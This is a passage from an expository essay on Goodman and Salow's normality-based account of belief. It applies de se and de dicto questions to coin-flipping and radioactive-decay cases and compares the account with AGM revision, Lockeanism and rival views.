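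Lewis marks a place by a time and an individual. Marking it by evidence instead is harmless for a single onlooker who keeps count of the flips, because every flip changes the evidence. But it merges any two moments at which the agent has the same evidence, such as the start and end of the pause between two flips.

Goodman and Salow (2022), in *Epistemology Normalized*, give a reason to keep the state and the evidence separate. Learning something does not always narrow down the centred worlds you might be in. Before you step on a scale, your evidence normally entails that you have not yet weighed yourself, and afterwards it entails that you have, so no centred world is compatible with your evidence at both times.

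The same is true of the coin. After two tails, the onlooker might be in (3, E<sub>2</sub>), (4, E<sub>2</sub>), (5, E<sub>2</sub>) and so on. After three, they might be in (4, E<sub>3</sub>), (5, E<sub>3</sub>) and so on. The two lists have no members in common, but the set of states has shrunk from {3, 4, 5, …} to {4, 5, 6, …}. Goodman and Salow therefore define discovering a proposition *p* as keeping the same state while strengthening the evidence, that is, moving from (*s*, E) to (*s*, E ∩ *p*), where E ∩ *p* is the overlap of E and *p*.

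### From one question to many partitions

A question Q is now a partition of the set of pairs. In the table below, each row is a body of evidence, each column is a state, and each number is the answer to "How many more times?" at that centred world. A dash means the evidence rules out the state.

| Evidence | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E<sub>0</sub> (no tails yet) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
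| E<sub>1</sub> (one tail) | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| E<sub>2</sub> (two tails) | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E<sub>3</sub> (three tails) | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| E<sub>4</sub> (four tails) | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The cells of "How many more times?" are diagonals, such as the one that contains every 3. The cells of "How many times in total?" are columns. We can likewise turn any partition of states into a partition of pairs by putting two pairs in the same cell exactly when their states are in the same cell. De dicto questions are therefore a special case of the new model, and Goodman and Salow note that the extended rule gives the same results for them as the original.

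To say which answers an agent should believe, we need their probabilities. Goodman and Salow assign prior probabilities only to sets of states, because they want the prior to match the objective chances, and plausibly only histories have chances. Before the first flip, there is a 1/32 chance that the coin will first land heads on flip five. But no chance is defined for the present moment falling between the second and third flips. "Three more flips" also has no prior probability, since it is a diagonal of the table and not a set of states.

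Given a particular body of evidence, though, "three more flips" does have a probability. In this model, an agent's evidence always entails what that evidence is, so an agent with evidence E knows which row of the table they are in. All they can be unsure about is the state. Q divides the pairs in that row into cells, and if we drop E from each pair, we get a division of the states in E. In symbols, for each cell *q* of Q,

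*q*<sub>E</sub> = {*s* ∈ E : (*s*, E) ∈ *q*}.

The non-empty sets of this kind make up Q<sub>E</sub>. Q<sub>E</sub> is a partition of E because each state *s* in E forms exactly one pair with E, and that pair is in exactly one cell of Q.

Every cell of Q<sub>E</sub> is a set of states, so we can calculate its probability by dividing its prior probability by the probability of E. The cell for "three more flips" is {3} before the first flip, {4} after one tail and {5} after two. Its probability is 1/8 before the first flip, 1/16 divided by 1/2 after one tail, and 1/32 divided by 1/4 after two. All three equal 1/8, although they are probabilities of different states.

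This method works because the agent knows their own row. An agent who was unsure how many flips had happened might also need probabilities for different places within one history, and a prior on states does not contain these.

### Which answers the agent believes

The rule for belief is the same as before: the agent believes that the true answer is among the most probable ones, keeping enough of them to reach the threshold *t*, along with any that tie with the last. If [*s*]<sub>E</sub> is the cell of Q<sub>E</sub> that contains the state *s*, the states that the agent's beliefs leave open are

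B(E) = {*s* ∈ E : Pr({*s*′ ∈ E : Pr([*s*′]<sub>E</sub> | E) > Pr([*s*]<sub>E</sub> | E)} | E) < *t*}.

The inner set contains every state whose answer is more probable than that of *s*. The agent leaves *s* open if the total probability of that set is below the threshold *t*, and rules *s* out otherwise.

For example, suppose four answers have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, and the threshold is 90 per cent. The top two total only 80 per cent, but the third brings the total to 95 per cent, so the agent keeps three answers and rules out the last. Now suppose the question is how a fair die will land, and the threshold is 80 per cent. Any five sides total about 83 per cent, but all six are equally likely, so there is no reason to leave out one in particular. The agent therefore keeps all six and believes nothing about the result.

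An answer's own probability therefore does not decide whether the agent rules it out. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket has a probability of only 0.1 per cent, but the agent rules out none of them because no ticket is likelier to win than any other. (A recent rival account, which Pearson (2025), in *Belief revision revised*, defends, starts from the simple idea that one may rule out a possibility just in case it is sufficiently improbable.)

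The agent believes a claim about the history if it is true in every state in B(E). As a result, the agent believes whatever follows from their beliefs, and everything they believe has a probability of at least *t*. Lockeanism, the better-known view that people should believe every claim whose probability reaches the threshold, does not guarantee that they believe what follows from their beliefs. With a threshold of 99 per cent, a Lockean onlooker believes before the first flip that there will be at most seven flips and that there won't be exactly seven, since each claim has a probability of 127/128, or about 99.2 per cent. It follows that there will be at most six, but the onlooker does not believe this, because its probability is only 63/64, or about 98.4 per cent. Goodman and Salow reject Lockeanism because of consequences like this.

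### Deriving the rule from normality

Goodman and Salow derive this rule from the idea that people are entitled to believe that their circumstances are not especially abnormal. They use "normal" as a technical term and say that "plausible" might have been a more natural word.

They need two relations between centred worlds with the same evidence. The pair (*s*, E) is *at least as normal* as (*s*′, E) if its answer to Q is at least as probable, given E. To define the second relation, let the degree of normality of a centred world, *d*, be the probability, given E, that things are no more normal than they are there. Then (*s*, E) is *sufficiently more normal* than (*s*′, E) if

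1 − *d*(*s*′, E) / *d*(*s*, E) ≥ *t*.

A centred world *s* is sufficiently more normal than *s*′ if, given that things are no more normal than in *s*, the probability that they are more normal than in *s*′ is at least *t*. An agent's beliefs rule out a centred world if some other centred world with the same evidence is sufficiently more normal.

The belief rule follows in a few steps:

1. There is always a most probable answer. The probabilities of the answers sum to 1, so only finitely many of them can be above any given positive number.
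2. A centred world with a most probable answer has a degree of normality of 1, which is the highest possible, because it is certain that things are no more normal than that.
3. The left-hand side of the inequality is largest when *d*(*s*, E) is largest. So if any centred world is sufficiently more normal than (*s*′, E), one with a degree of 1 is.
4. The agent therefore rules out *s*′ exactly when 1 − *d*(*s*′, E) is at least *t*.
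5. But 1 − *d*(*s*′, E) is the total probability of the answers that are more probable than the answer in *s*′. So the agent leaves *s*′ open exactly when this total is below *t*, as the rule says.

The threshold *t* has to be above zero. If it were zero, every centred world would be sufficiently more normal than itself, and agents would rule out everything. The 2021 paper also allowed *t* = 0, but Goodman and Salow later corrected this.

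Belief depends only on comparisons with the most normal centred worlds, but Goodman and Salow define the relation for all centred worlds because they also use it to model knowledge, which depends on how normal the agent's actual circumstances are. They consider two definitions of knowledge. On the one they associate with Robert Stalnaker, an agent's knowledge leaves open everything their beliefs leave open and everything at least as normal as the actual circumstances. On the one they associate with Timothy Williamson, it also leaves open whatever is less normal than the actual circumstances but not sufficiently less normal, which gives knowledge a margin for error.

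In the coin case, before the first flip, state *n* has degree 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, the probability that the coin first lands heads on flip *n* or later. With a threshold of 99 per cent, one state is sufficiently more normal than another if its number is at least seven lower. Suppose the coin will first land heads on the second flip. On Stalnaker's definition the onlooker knows that there will be at most seven flips, and on Williamson's only that there will be at most eight. If the coin will first land heads on the tenth flip, the belief that there will be at most seven flips is false, but the onlooker still knows that there will be at most ten on Stalnaker's definition, or at most sixteen on Williamson's.

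The definition of "sufficiently more normal" also has a consequence that Goodman and Salow point out and find odd. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets in a lottery, a million other people hold 1,000 each, and the question is who will win. Each of the others is slightly likelier to win than Alice, and the probability that one of them wins is far above 99 per cent. So the agent believes that Alice will lose, but does not believe this of anyone else, even though their chances are almost the same. This seems wrong to me as a description of what anyone should believe.

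They suggest also requiring that the more normal centred world's answer be sufficiently more probable. This would remove the belief about Alice but leave the coin case unchanged, because the probabilities of the coin's states halve at each step, as their degrees of normality do. In 2021 they preferred the amended definition, but Goodman and Salow later called themselves ambivalent about a similar one, since it gives up the simple rule for belief.

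### Why it is always seven flips

We can now apply the rule to "How many more times?", again with a threshold of 99 per cent. After any number of tails, the probability of one more flip is 1/2, of two more 1/4, and of three more 1/8. The first six answers have a total probability of 1 − 1/64, or about 98.4 per cent, which falls short. Adding the seventh raises the total to 1 − 1/128, or about 99.2 per cent. So the onlooker keeps seven answers and believes that the coin will land heads within the next seven flips.

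| Tails seen | Flips in total, according to the onlooker | Flips still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| 1 | 2 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 1 to 7 |
| 10 | 11 to 17 | 1 to 7 |

Any threshold above 63/64 and up to 127/128 gives the same result. A threshold of 95 per cent would give five flips, and one of 99.9 per cent would give ten.

The number stays the same because the coin's remaining waiting time is memoryless, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on how long the onlooker has already waited. To reach the evidence E<sub>*x*</sub>, the coin must land tails *x* times, which has a probability of 1/2<sup>*x*</sup>. For there to be exactly *k* more flips, the state must be *x* + *k*, which has a prior probability of 1/2<sup>*x*+*k*</sup>. So the probability of exactly *k* more flips, given *x* tails, is

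(1/2<sup>*x*+*k*</sup>) / (1/2<sup>*x*</sup>) = 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.

The number of tails so far, *x*, has cancelled out, so the ranking of the answers and their running totals are the same after every tail, and the rule keeps the same seven answers.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If each trial independently succeeds with probability *h*, the probability of needing exactly *k* more trials is (1 − *h*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>*h*, which again does not depend on *x*. Goodman and Salow imagine rolling a hundred-sided die until it lands on 1. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the agent initially believes that this will take at most 230 rolls, and after every failure believes that it will take at most 230 more. A light bulb's lifetime is not memoryless, because an old bulb is more likely to fail soon than a new one.

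The onlooker's evidence matters too. Watching the flips removes states only from the low end, since each tail rules out the lowest remaining number. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) describes an agent who walks away before the first flip and later learns that the coin landed heads within seven flips. This evidence, {1, …, 7}, removes states from the high end. The agent already believed that there would be at most seven flips. Learning this gives the first six states a total probability of 126/127, or about 99.2 per cent, so relative to "How many times in total?", the agent now believes that there were at most six.

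### Two questions, the same beliefs

"How many more times?" and "How many times in total?" lead to the same beliefs about the coin after every tail, so the fact that the first question is de se does not explain why the onlooker's belief stays at seven flips.

For someone who has counted the tails, both questions put each remaining state in its own cell, so the two questions have the same Q<sub>E</sub> for every body of evidence a watcher can have.

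The belief rule uses only E, the prior, the threshold and Q<sub>E</sub>, and these are the same for both questions. After two tails, the rule leaves open the states from 3 to 9 on either question. We can describe this as the belief that there will be at most nine flips in total, or at most seven more. The seven-flip result already appears in the main text of Goodman and Salow's 2021 paper, where the question is the de dicto "On what flip does the coin land heads?"

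The two partitions of centred worlds still match answers across rows differently, because one consists of diagonals and the other of columns. But the rule compares answers only within a row, so even if we matched them across rows at random, and produced a question that nobody would ever ask, the onlooker's beliefs about the coin would be the same.

Goodman and Salow remark that their extended models in effect make the question about the state depend on the agent's evidence. If we replaced Q with a list that gives a partition of states for each body of evidence, the rule would give the same beliefs. Each partition on the list is a de dicto question, such as "How many flips come after the second?" for an onlooker who has seen two tails. The list leaves out only which answers to its different questions count as the same answer. On Lewis's picture, the onlooker keeps wondering the same thing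 after each flip because those answers count as the same. So the model can represent an onlooker who keeps wondering about a single question, but the beliefs it assigns are not evidence that anyone does.

The equivalence requires that the questions separate every state the onlooker's evidence leaves open, that the onlooker is watching the flips, and that each answer has a probability above zero. Coarser questions, such as whether the flipping will end within three more flips, can divide a row in different places from their de dicto counterparts, which can lead to different beliefs.

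## When does the de se question change what one should believe?

For someone watching a single coin being flipped, "How many more times will it be flipped?" and "How many times will it be flipped in total?" lead to the same beliefs about the coin. Coarser questions, with answers like "soon" and "much later", can lead to different beliefs. Goodman and Salow show this with a case they call Flipping for All Heads, in which someone repeatedly flips a hundred fair coins at once until they all land heads together.

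Each round succeeds with a chance of 1/2<sup>100</sup>, so success takes about 10<sup>30</sup> rounds on average. At one round per second, that is about three trillion times the age of the universe. Before the first round, it seems reasonable to believe that success won't come in the next few rounds but will come within some enormous number of rounds. After a failure, it seems reasonable to believe the same about the rounds that remain. Goodman and Salow call such beliefs two-sided.

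The question "How many more rounds?" does not produce a two-sided belief. The most likely answer is always "one", because success on any later round requires the rounds before it to fail. The belief rule keeps the most probable answers until their total probability reaches the threshold, so it always keeps "one". Goodman and Salow therefore use a question with three answers: success will come extremely soon, an extremely long time from now, or in between.

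### A version with smaller numbers

Suppose each round succeeds with a chance of 1 per cent and the threshold for belief is 90 per cent. The chance that *k* rounds in a row all fail is .99<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within the next 5 rounds | 1 − .99<sup>5</sup> | .049 |
| Between 6 and 500 rounds from now | .99<sup>5</sup> − .99<sup>500</sup> | .944 |
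| Later than that | .99<sup>500</sup> | .007 |

The middle answer's probability reaches the threshold on its own, so the onlooker believes that success will come between 6 and 500 rounds from now. Past failures don't affect the chances of later rounds, so the three probabilities and this belief stay the same after every failure.

Now compare a de dicto question whose answers are "rounds 1 to 5", "rounds 6 to 500" and "after round 500". Before the first round, it leads to the same belief. But its cells don't move as time passes, and the two questions soon come apart:

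| Failures so far | Chance of success by round 500 | Belief on the de dicto question | Belief on the de se question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .993 | rounds 6 to 500 | rounds 6 to 500 |
| 270 | .901 | rounds 271 to 500 | rounds 276 to 770 |
| 400 | .634 | none | rounds 406 to 900 |
| 490 | .096 | after round 500 | rounds 496 to 990 |

On the de dicto question, the onlooker gives up the belief in success by round 500 after 271 failures, when its chance drops just below 90 per cent. After 400 failures, the chance of success in rounds 401 to 500 is only about 63 per cent, so the onlooker has no view about when success will come. From the fifth failure to the 489th, the onlooker also leaves open that the next round will succeed, and so loses the two-sided belief almost at once.

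### Learning something one already believed

The standard theory of how beliefs should change is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it is still at the core of the field. On this theory, people who learn something compatible with their beliefs should add it, draw the consequences and give up nothing. If they already believed it, their beliefs should not change.

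The single coin already conflicts with part of this. An onlooker believes that there will be at most seven flips but hasn't ruled out that the first will land tails. After seeing it land tails, the onlooker leaves open that there will be eight. This isn't a case of losing a belief by learning something one already believed, though, because the onlooker didn't already believe that the first flip would land tails.

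Flipping for All Heads is such a case. In the small version, the onlooker first believes that success will come on one of rounds 6 to 500, and so believes that round 1 will fail. After round 1 fails, the onlooker believes that success will come on one of rounds 7 to 501. So learning something they already believed made them stop believing that success will come by round 500 and start believing that round 6 will fail.

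A de dicto question can never make someone give up a belief in this way. Suppose a person believes *p* and then learns *p*. Every answer that their beliefs leave open lies entirely inside *p*, so learning *p* multiplies its probability by 1 divided by the probability of *p*. No other answer's probability grows by a larger factor. The answers they had left open are therefore still more probable than the rest, and their total probability is still at or above the threshold, so the rule does not bring back anything they had ruled out.

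This argument assumes that the answers cover the same states before and after the discovery. On the de se question, the answer "between 6 and 500 rounds from now" covers rounds 6 to 500 at first, but rounds 7 to 501 after one failure.

The next table lists which principles of belief revision still hold. Most of the results come from Goodman and Salow. The second column is for de dicto questions where evidence can eliminate answers but not change the relative probabilities of those that remain. The last column is for Lockeanism, the view that one should believe whatever is probable enough.

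| Principle | De dicto, evidence only eliminates answers | Any de dicto question | De se question | Lockeanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning something you hadn't ruled out never makes you give up a belief | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Learning something you hadn't ruled out never makes you reverse a belief | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Learning something you believed never gives you a new belief | fails | fails | fails | fails |
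| Learning something you believed never makes you give up a belief | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| Learning something you believed never makes you reverse a belief | holds | holds | holds above .62 | holds above .62 |
| If you believe something, you can't be certain to believe the opposite after your next discovery | holds | holds above .5 | holds above .5 | holds above .5 |

You reverse a belief when you go from believing something to believing its negation. In an example from Goodman and Salow, a deck of cards has a 90 per cent chance of being ordinary and a 10 per cent chance of being a trick deck of 52 aces of spades. The question is only whether the deck is ordinary, and the threshold for belief is 85 per cent, so you believe that it is. You then draw an ace of spades, which you hadn't ruled out. The probability of a trick deck is now .1/(.1 + .9/52), or about 85.2 per cent, so you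 believe that the deck is not ordinary.

The figure of .62 comes from the case in which someone believes *p* and *q*, learns *p*, and then believes not-*q*. At the start, *p* and *q* each had a probability of at least the threshold *t*. Given *p*, not-*q* had a probability of at least *t*, so its initial probability was at least *t*<sup>2</sup>. The probabilities of *q* and not-*q* add up to 1, so *t* + *t*<sup>2</sup> can be at most 1, which means *t* can be at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about .618. In the last row, every possible discovery would make not-*q* at least *t* probable, so not-*q* is already at least *t* probable. If *t* is above one half, *q* cannot be at least *t* probable too.

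So only one of the principles that held for every de dicto question fails for the de se question. But Goodman and Salow think the failure extends to knowledge. Suppose that in the small version success will come on round 200. The onlooker is then in one of the most normal centred worlds, where, on Goodman and Salow's account, all of the onlooker's beliefs amount to knowledge. Before the first round, the onlooker knows that round 1 will fail and that success will come by round 500. After learning that round 1 failed, the onlooker no longer knows that success will come by round 500.

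Goodman and Salow's *Epistemology Normalized* uses the same reasoning against a principle called inductive anti-dogmatism, according to which you know *q* after discovering *p* only if you already knew that either *p* is false or *q* is true. The onlooker comes to know that round 6 will fail by discovering that round 1 failed. But beforehand, for all they knew, round 1 would fail and round 6 would succeed.

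There is a probabilistic reason to be suspicious of this result. As the philosopher Roger White has emphasised, discovering *p* can never raise the probability of "not-*p* or *q*". Here the probability that round 6 will fail drops from about .9905 to .9904 just as the onlooker starts to believe that it will fail. Goodman and Salow answer that belief depends both on a claim's own probability and on how probable the more normal alternatives are. That answer works well for the agent who learns after the event that a single coin landed heads within seven flips, and so comes to believe that there were at most six. In the case of the hundred coins, the main change is that round 6 has moved from the "in between" cell to the "very soon" cell. Whether this can justify a new belief depends on whether the cells are justified.

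### Waiting for an atom to decay

Goodman and Salow also find a two-sided belief natural in their radioactive atom case, Decay. The atom is of a kind that lasts one year on average. Like the coins, it is memoryless, so however long it has lasted, the chance that it decays within the next *r* years is 1 − e<sup>−*r*</sup>. They compare this to waiting for your next urge to sneeze, or for an email from someone who writes only occasionally. You think it won't happen in the next second but will happen within a decade.

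They make the question as fine as possible by asking "How long from now will the atom decay?" Every length of time is a separate answer with probability zero, so the rule ranks the answers by probability density instead of probability. The density is the height of a curve, and the area under the curve between two times is the probability that the atom decays between them.

To draw this curve, we need to place the answers along a line, using what Goodman and Salow call a measuring function. The simplest choice is to place "*r* years from now" at the point *r*. The height of the curve there is e<sup>−*r*</sup>, which is greatest when *r* is zero, so on this scale the most normal possibility is that the atom decays now. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the agent believes only that the atom will decay within the next 2.3 years.

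The alternative is to place "*r* years from now" at the natural logarithm of *r*. On this scale, one day is as far from ten days as one year is from ten years. The new curve follows in four steps:

1. Let *x* be the position of an answer, so that *x* = ln *r* and *r* = e<sup>*x*</sup>.
2. The chance that the true answer lies to the left of *x* is the chance of decay within *r* years, which is 1 − e<sup>−*r*</sup>, or 1 − e<sup>−e<sup>*x*</sup></sup>.
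3. The height of the curve is the rate at which this chance grows as *x* increases, which is e<sup>*x*</sup> × e<sup>−e<sup>*x*</sup></sup>.
4. Since e<sup>*x*</sup> is *r*, the height is *r*e<sup>−*r*</sup>.

This curve rises from zero to a peak at one year and then falls. The agent rules out both tails and believes that the atom will decay between *a* and *b* years from now. The curve must have the same height at *a* and *b*, so *a*e<sup>−*a*</sup> = *b*e<sup>−*b*</sup>, and the interval must contain 90 per cent of the probability, so e<sup>−*a*</sup> − e<sup>−*b*</sup> = .9. This gives *a* ≈ .084 and *b* ≈ 3.93. So at every moment until the atom decays, the agent believes that it will last at least another month but not another four years.

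Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't change the probability of any interval. The next 2.3 years and the interval from .084 to 3.93 years each have a probability of 90 per cent. The scale only affects which of the many 90 per cent intervals the agent believes in.

### Why the logarithmic scale is not enough

A de dicto question about the time between the atom's creation and its decay, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives the same result at the moment of creation, when the two questions match.

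Now suppose the atom has reached the age of *s* years. The density of decay at age *u* is still proportional to *u*e<sup>−*u*</sup>, but only ages above *s* remain possible. The density peaks at one year, so once the atom is a year old, immediate decay is the most normal possibility. The agent then believes only that the atom will decay within the next 2.3 years, just as on the plain scale.

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the two-sided belief disappears much earlier. The agent rules out immediate decay only while the ages with a greater density than *s* have a total probability of at least 90 per cent. These ages lie between *s* and *b*, the point on the other side of the peak where the curve has the same height. Their total probability is exactly 90 per cent when *b* − *s* = ln 10. Because the heights are equal, *b*/*s* = e<sup>*b*−*s*</sup>, which is then 10. So *b* is 10*s*, and *s*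 is (ln 10)/9, or about .256 years. The agent therefore stops ruling out immediate decay after roughly three months.

Goodman and Salow don't find this surprising. Intuitively, it would be odd for the atom to decay *right now*, and they argue that we cannot express this oddity without de se notions.

### What fixes the cells and the scale?

The two-sided belief therefore depends on a de se question together with a particular way of grouping or spacing its answers. The results are sensitive to that choice. Here is what an agent with a threshold of 90 per cent would believe about the atom on four different scales:

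| Position of "*r* years from now" | Density | Belief about the time left |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | e<sup>−*r*</sup> | at most 2.3 years |
| square root of *r* | proportional to √*r* × e<sup>−*r*</sup> | 6 days to 2.5 years |
| logarithm of *r* | *r*e<sup>−*r*</sup> | 1 month to 3.9 years |
| chance of decay within *r* years | the same everywhere | none |

On the last scale all the answers are equally normal, so the agent believes nothing beyond the evidence. Goodman and Salow argue for the logarithmic scale on the grounds that it is mathematically natural and that psychological research shows people perceive durations this way. This research may explain why people have two-sided beliefs about atoms, but it's less clear why it would entitle them to those beliefs.

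The scale is also available only if the answers have probability zero. When they have positive probabilities, Goodman and Salow rank them by probability. Suppose we ask how many whole seconds will pass before the atom decays. The atom is slightly more likely to decay in the first second than in any other, and the agent believes only that it will decay within about 2.3 years. Counting in whole seconds hardly changes the question, but the agent no longer believes that the atom will last another month.

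The result in the coin case is just as sensitive to the choice of cells. Goodman and Salow admit that the three-cell model is crude, and suggest a question with the answers "1 to 10", "11 to 100", "101 to 1,000" and so on. With a success chance of 1 per cent per round, the first three have probabilities of about .096, .538 and .366. The second and third add up to .904, so the onlooker believes that success will come between 11 and 1,000 rounds from now. But suppose the answers are "1 to 10", "11 to 500" and "later". The middle answer has a probability of only .898, so the onlooker cannot rule out "1 to 10". Whether they believe that the next ten rounds will fail therefore depends on whether a later boundary is at 500 or 1,000, which seems to have nothing to do with the next ten rounds.

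Crude cells also create jumps in normality. In the small version, success on round 6 is sufficiently more normal than success on round 5, though the two are adjacent and about equally likely. The logarithmic scale has no such jumps, because the curve is smooth. This is a reason to prefer the model of the atom, but the coins have no exact counterpart to it as long as "How many more rounds?" has answers with positive probabilities.

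Critics can raise this point against question-relative belief in general. If a claim has a probability of at least *t*, where *t* is above one half, the agent believes it relative to the question of whether it is true. Conversely, whatever an agent believes relative to any question has a probability of at least *t*. So if every question were allowed, the claims an agent believes relative to some question would be exactly those a Lockean believes. The theory adds to Lockeanism only the requirement that beliefs fit together within a single question, and that requirement is only as informative as our account of which question applies.

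But there are good reasons to want some relativity of this kind. Goodman and Salow imagine a computer that will turn on with a probability of .99999 and then display a random ten-digit number. Each number has a probability of about one in ten billion, while a blank screen has a probability of one in a hundred thousand. If we treat every display as a separate answer, the blank screen is the most probable one, and the agent doesn't believe that the computer will turn on. Grouping the numbers into a single answer gives the right result, that the agent believes it will. Any theory that ranks possibilities by probability needs some such grouping.

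Goodman and Salow think that the relevant question is typically the one under discussion in the conversation where someone describes what the agent believes. They add that this may make some counterexamples to principles of belief revision hard to pin down, since paying attention to a discovery tends to change the question. The same may be true of the hundred coins. If I ask whether the onlooker still believes that success will come by round 500, I have made that the question. Relative to it, the onlooker believes this both before and after round 1 fails, with a probability of over 99 per cent each time. So we can describe the lost belief only in a conversation that is still about "soon" and "much later", and the prediction that it is lost is hard to test because asking about it tends to change the question.

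### One question or many?

One can also defend the principle that learning what you already believed never makes you lose a belief. The principle holds relative to any one partition of states, and the onlooker loses a belief only because the relevant partition changes after every round. As the case of the ten people flipping coins showed, beliefs can change with the question even when the evidence stays the same. On this view, the principle is sound, but we should apply it only when the question about the state stays fixed.

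Goodman and Salow hold that the onlooker has the same question throughout, namely how long it will be from now until all the coins land heads. As with the single coin, a list of de dicto questions would produce the same beliefs, so the formal model cannot settle this dispute. If people's questions are partitions of centred worlds, the onlooker keeps a single question and violates the principle.

The intuition gives no reason to prefer either description. Whichever is right, the onlooker at first believes that success will come by round 500, and stops believing this after one failure. An ordinary principle about belief and evidence that does not mention questions would rule out this change.

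### Is it reasonable to believe "not soon"?

If the two-sided belief is unreasonable, none of this matters much. It may be unreasonable because it is certain to be false at some point. Just before success, the onlooker wrongly believes that success won't come within the next five rounds. In every history with at least five rounds, the onlooker holds this false belief exactly five times, and can know this in advance. But an onlooker who believes only that success will come within the next 230 rounds is never wrong if it comes by round 230.

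This doesn't show that the belief is unreasonable at any particular time, since its probability is about 95 per cent each time. Many ordinary beliefs have the same feature. Goodman and Salow describe a bus that has had the same driver every day for months. You believe that you'll have the same driver tomorrow, although you know that someday this belief will be false. They argue that rejecting such beliefs would lead to a problematic scepticism about whether we can ever know that the next observation will fit the pattern of earlier ones. They make a similar point about a new light bulb, which you expect to last a while but not forever.

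The bus and the bulb are better evidence for two-sided beliefs in general than for the belief about the coins. Months of seeing the same driver are evidence of a stable arrangement, whereas the onlooker watching the coins already knows the chances and learns nothing about them from a failure. Someone could therefore accept the belief about the driver but hold that, when the chances are known, one should assign the probabilities and believe nothing further.

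Martin Smith holds a view of this kind. On his account, an event is abnormal if it would require a special explanation, and a fair coin landing heads requires no more explanation than its landing tails. So all outcomes of a series of fair flips are equally normal, however long the series, and the onlooker should believe nothing about when the coins will succeed beyond what the evidence entails. If Smith is right, the onlooker should give up the upper limit on the waiting time as well as the lower one.

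Goodman and Salow agree that a single fair flip cannot make one possibility *sufficiently* more normal than another. But they think it can make a small difference, and that small differences add up. Their main argument concerns a bag that contains a fair coin and a double-headed one. You pick one, flip it a hundred times and see only heads. Surely you can now learn that the coin is double-headed. But if a hundred heads from the fair coin is as normal as any other outcome, and learning about the flips doesn't change what is normal, then you cannot rule out that the coin is fair. Smith accepts that, similarly, seeing the same person win a lottery fifty years in a row would not justify believing that the lottery was rigged. Goodman and Salow find this unacceptably sceptical, because scientists discover laws in much the same way as you discover that the coin is double-headed. The worry also applies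 to measurement, since instrument errors come partly from the combined effect of many small chance events.

In *Giving Your Knowledge Half a Chance*, Bacon makes a related argument about a thousand fair coins. He argues that if the possibility that the coins are fair and will all land heads is open before you see the flips, it will surely still be open after you see them. So to learn that a set of coins is double-headed, you need to know beforehand that they won't all land heads if they are fair. In his more direct example, your bank password is a random string of ten digits, and a hacker has made a single guess. It seems clear that you know the guess failed, though its chance of success was as real as that of any sequence of coin flips.

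Goodman and Salow cannot use the first of Bacon's arguments as it stands. In one of their models, you leave open at the start that the coin is fair and will land heads every time, but you can still rule this out after seeing the flips, because the evidence changes which possibilities are normal. The password example doesn't depend on this. It supports the claim that we can know improbable things won't happen even when they need no special explanation, which is enough to resist Smith. But it gives no reason to group the next five rounds together and contrast them with the 495 after that, so it supports the possibility of two-sided beliefs but not any particular one.

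### What a Lockean would believe

A Lockean with a threshold of 90 per cent can explain the intuition about the coins without appealing to a question. "Success will come between 6 and 500 rounds from now" has a probability of .944 after every failure, so the Lockean always believes it. After a failure in round 1, the Lockean still believes that success will come by round 500, because the probability drops only slightly, from .99343 to .99336. The Lockean gives up this belief after 271 failures, when its probability falls below the threshold.

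This seems a better account of that belief than the one from the de se question, on which a single failure is enough to remove it. But Lockeans cannot keep the principle either. At the start they believe that success will come by round 230, which has a probability of .9009, and that round 1 will fail. After round 1 fails, only 229 rounds remain before the deadline, the probability drops to .8999, and they lose the belief that success will come by then. So on both views, people can lose a belief by learning something they already believed, though on the Lockean view this happens only to beliefs close to the threshold.

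As with the single coin, the drawback is that the Lockean's beliefs are jointly inconsistent, because the Lockean believes that success will come within 500 rounds and also believes of each of those rounds that success won't come on it. Goodman and Salow add that nobody could know the most normal possibilities to be false, and that a person shouldn't dismiss a possibility without any hope of knowing that it is false. A reader who cares more about how beliefs change than about whether they are jointly consistent might weigh these objections differently.

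Pearson argues against a different principle, Anticipation, which says that if learning *e* and learning not-*e* would each make your belief in *p* unjustified, you aren't justified in believing *p* now. Pearson also argues that the leading theory of belief revision and several recent weakenings of it are false. Goodman and Salow reach a similar result with a de dicto question. A photographer following 101 celebrities on a hike finds a walking pole with fingerprints from one bare hand. Michael Jackson has a glove on his right hand and Beyoncé has one on her left, so each could have left the prints with only one hand, while everyone else could have used either. Jackson and Beyoncé are therefore each half as likely as any of the others to have dropped the pole. With a threshold of up to 99 per cent, the photographer believes that someone else dropped it. If the prints turn out to come from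 a left hand, Jackson is as likely as each of the 99 others, and the photographer gives up this belief. If they come from a right hand, Beyoncé is as likely as each of the 99, and the photographer gives it up too.

So principles of this kind can fail without any question about one's own place. On Pearson's rival account, one may rule out whatever is sufficiently improbable. Applied to the three cells of the small version with a cutoff of 5 per cent, this account also rules out "within the next 5 rounds" (.049) and "later" (.007), so it also leads to the two-sided belief. Applied to single rounds, it would rule out every one of them, since none has a chance above 1 per cent. A theory based on improbability therefore needs a rule for which possibilities it applies to, and for the coins this again means choosing between cells that move with the onlooker and cells that stay fixed.

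## What if the evidence does not settle where one is?

In the examples so far, every onlooker who wondered how many flips were left has kept count. Goodman and Salow's method of pairing a state with a body of evidence depends on this, because the evidence can identify a point in a history only if it changes from one point to the next.

### Losing count

Suppose an onlooker sees the coin land tails twice and then looks down at a book. A bell will ring when the coin lands heads, and it has not rung. The third flip is due about now and the fourth some minutes later, but the onlooker has no watch. So they know the coin has landed tails two or three times, but not which.

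In the five-flip history, the third flip happens at 12:05 and lands tails. Nothing the onlooker sees, hears or remembers changes at that moment, so their evidence is the same just before and just after the flip. But the answer to "How many more times?" goes from three to two.

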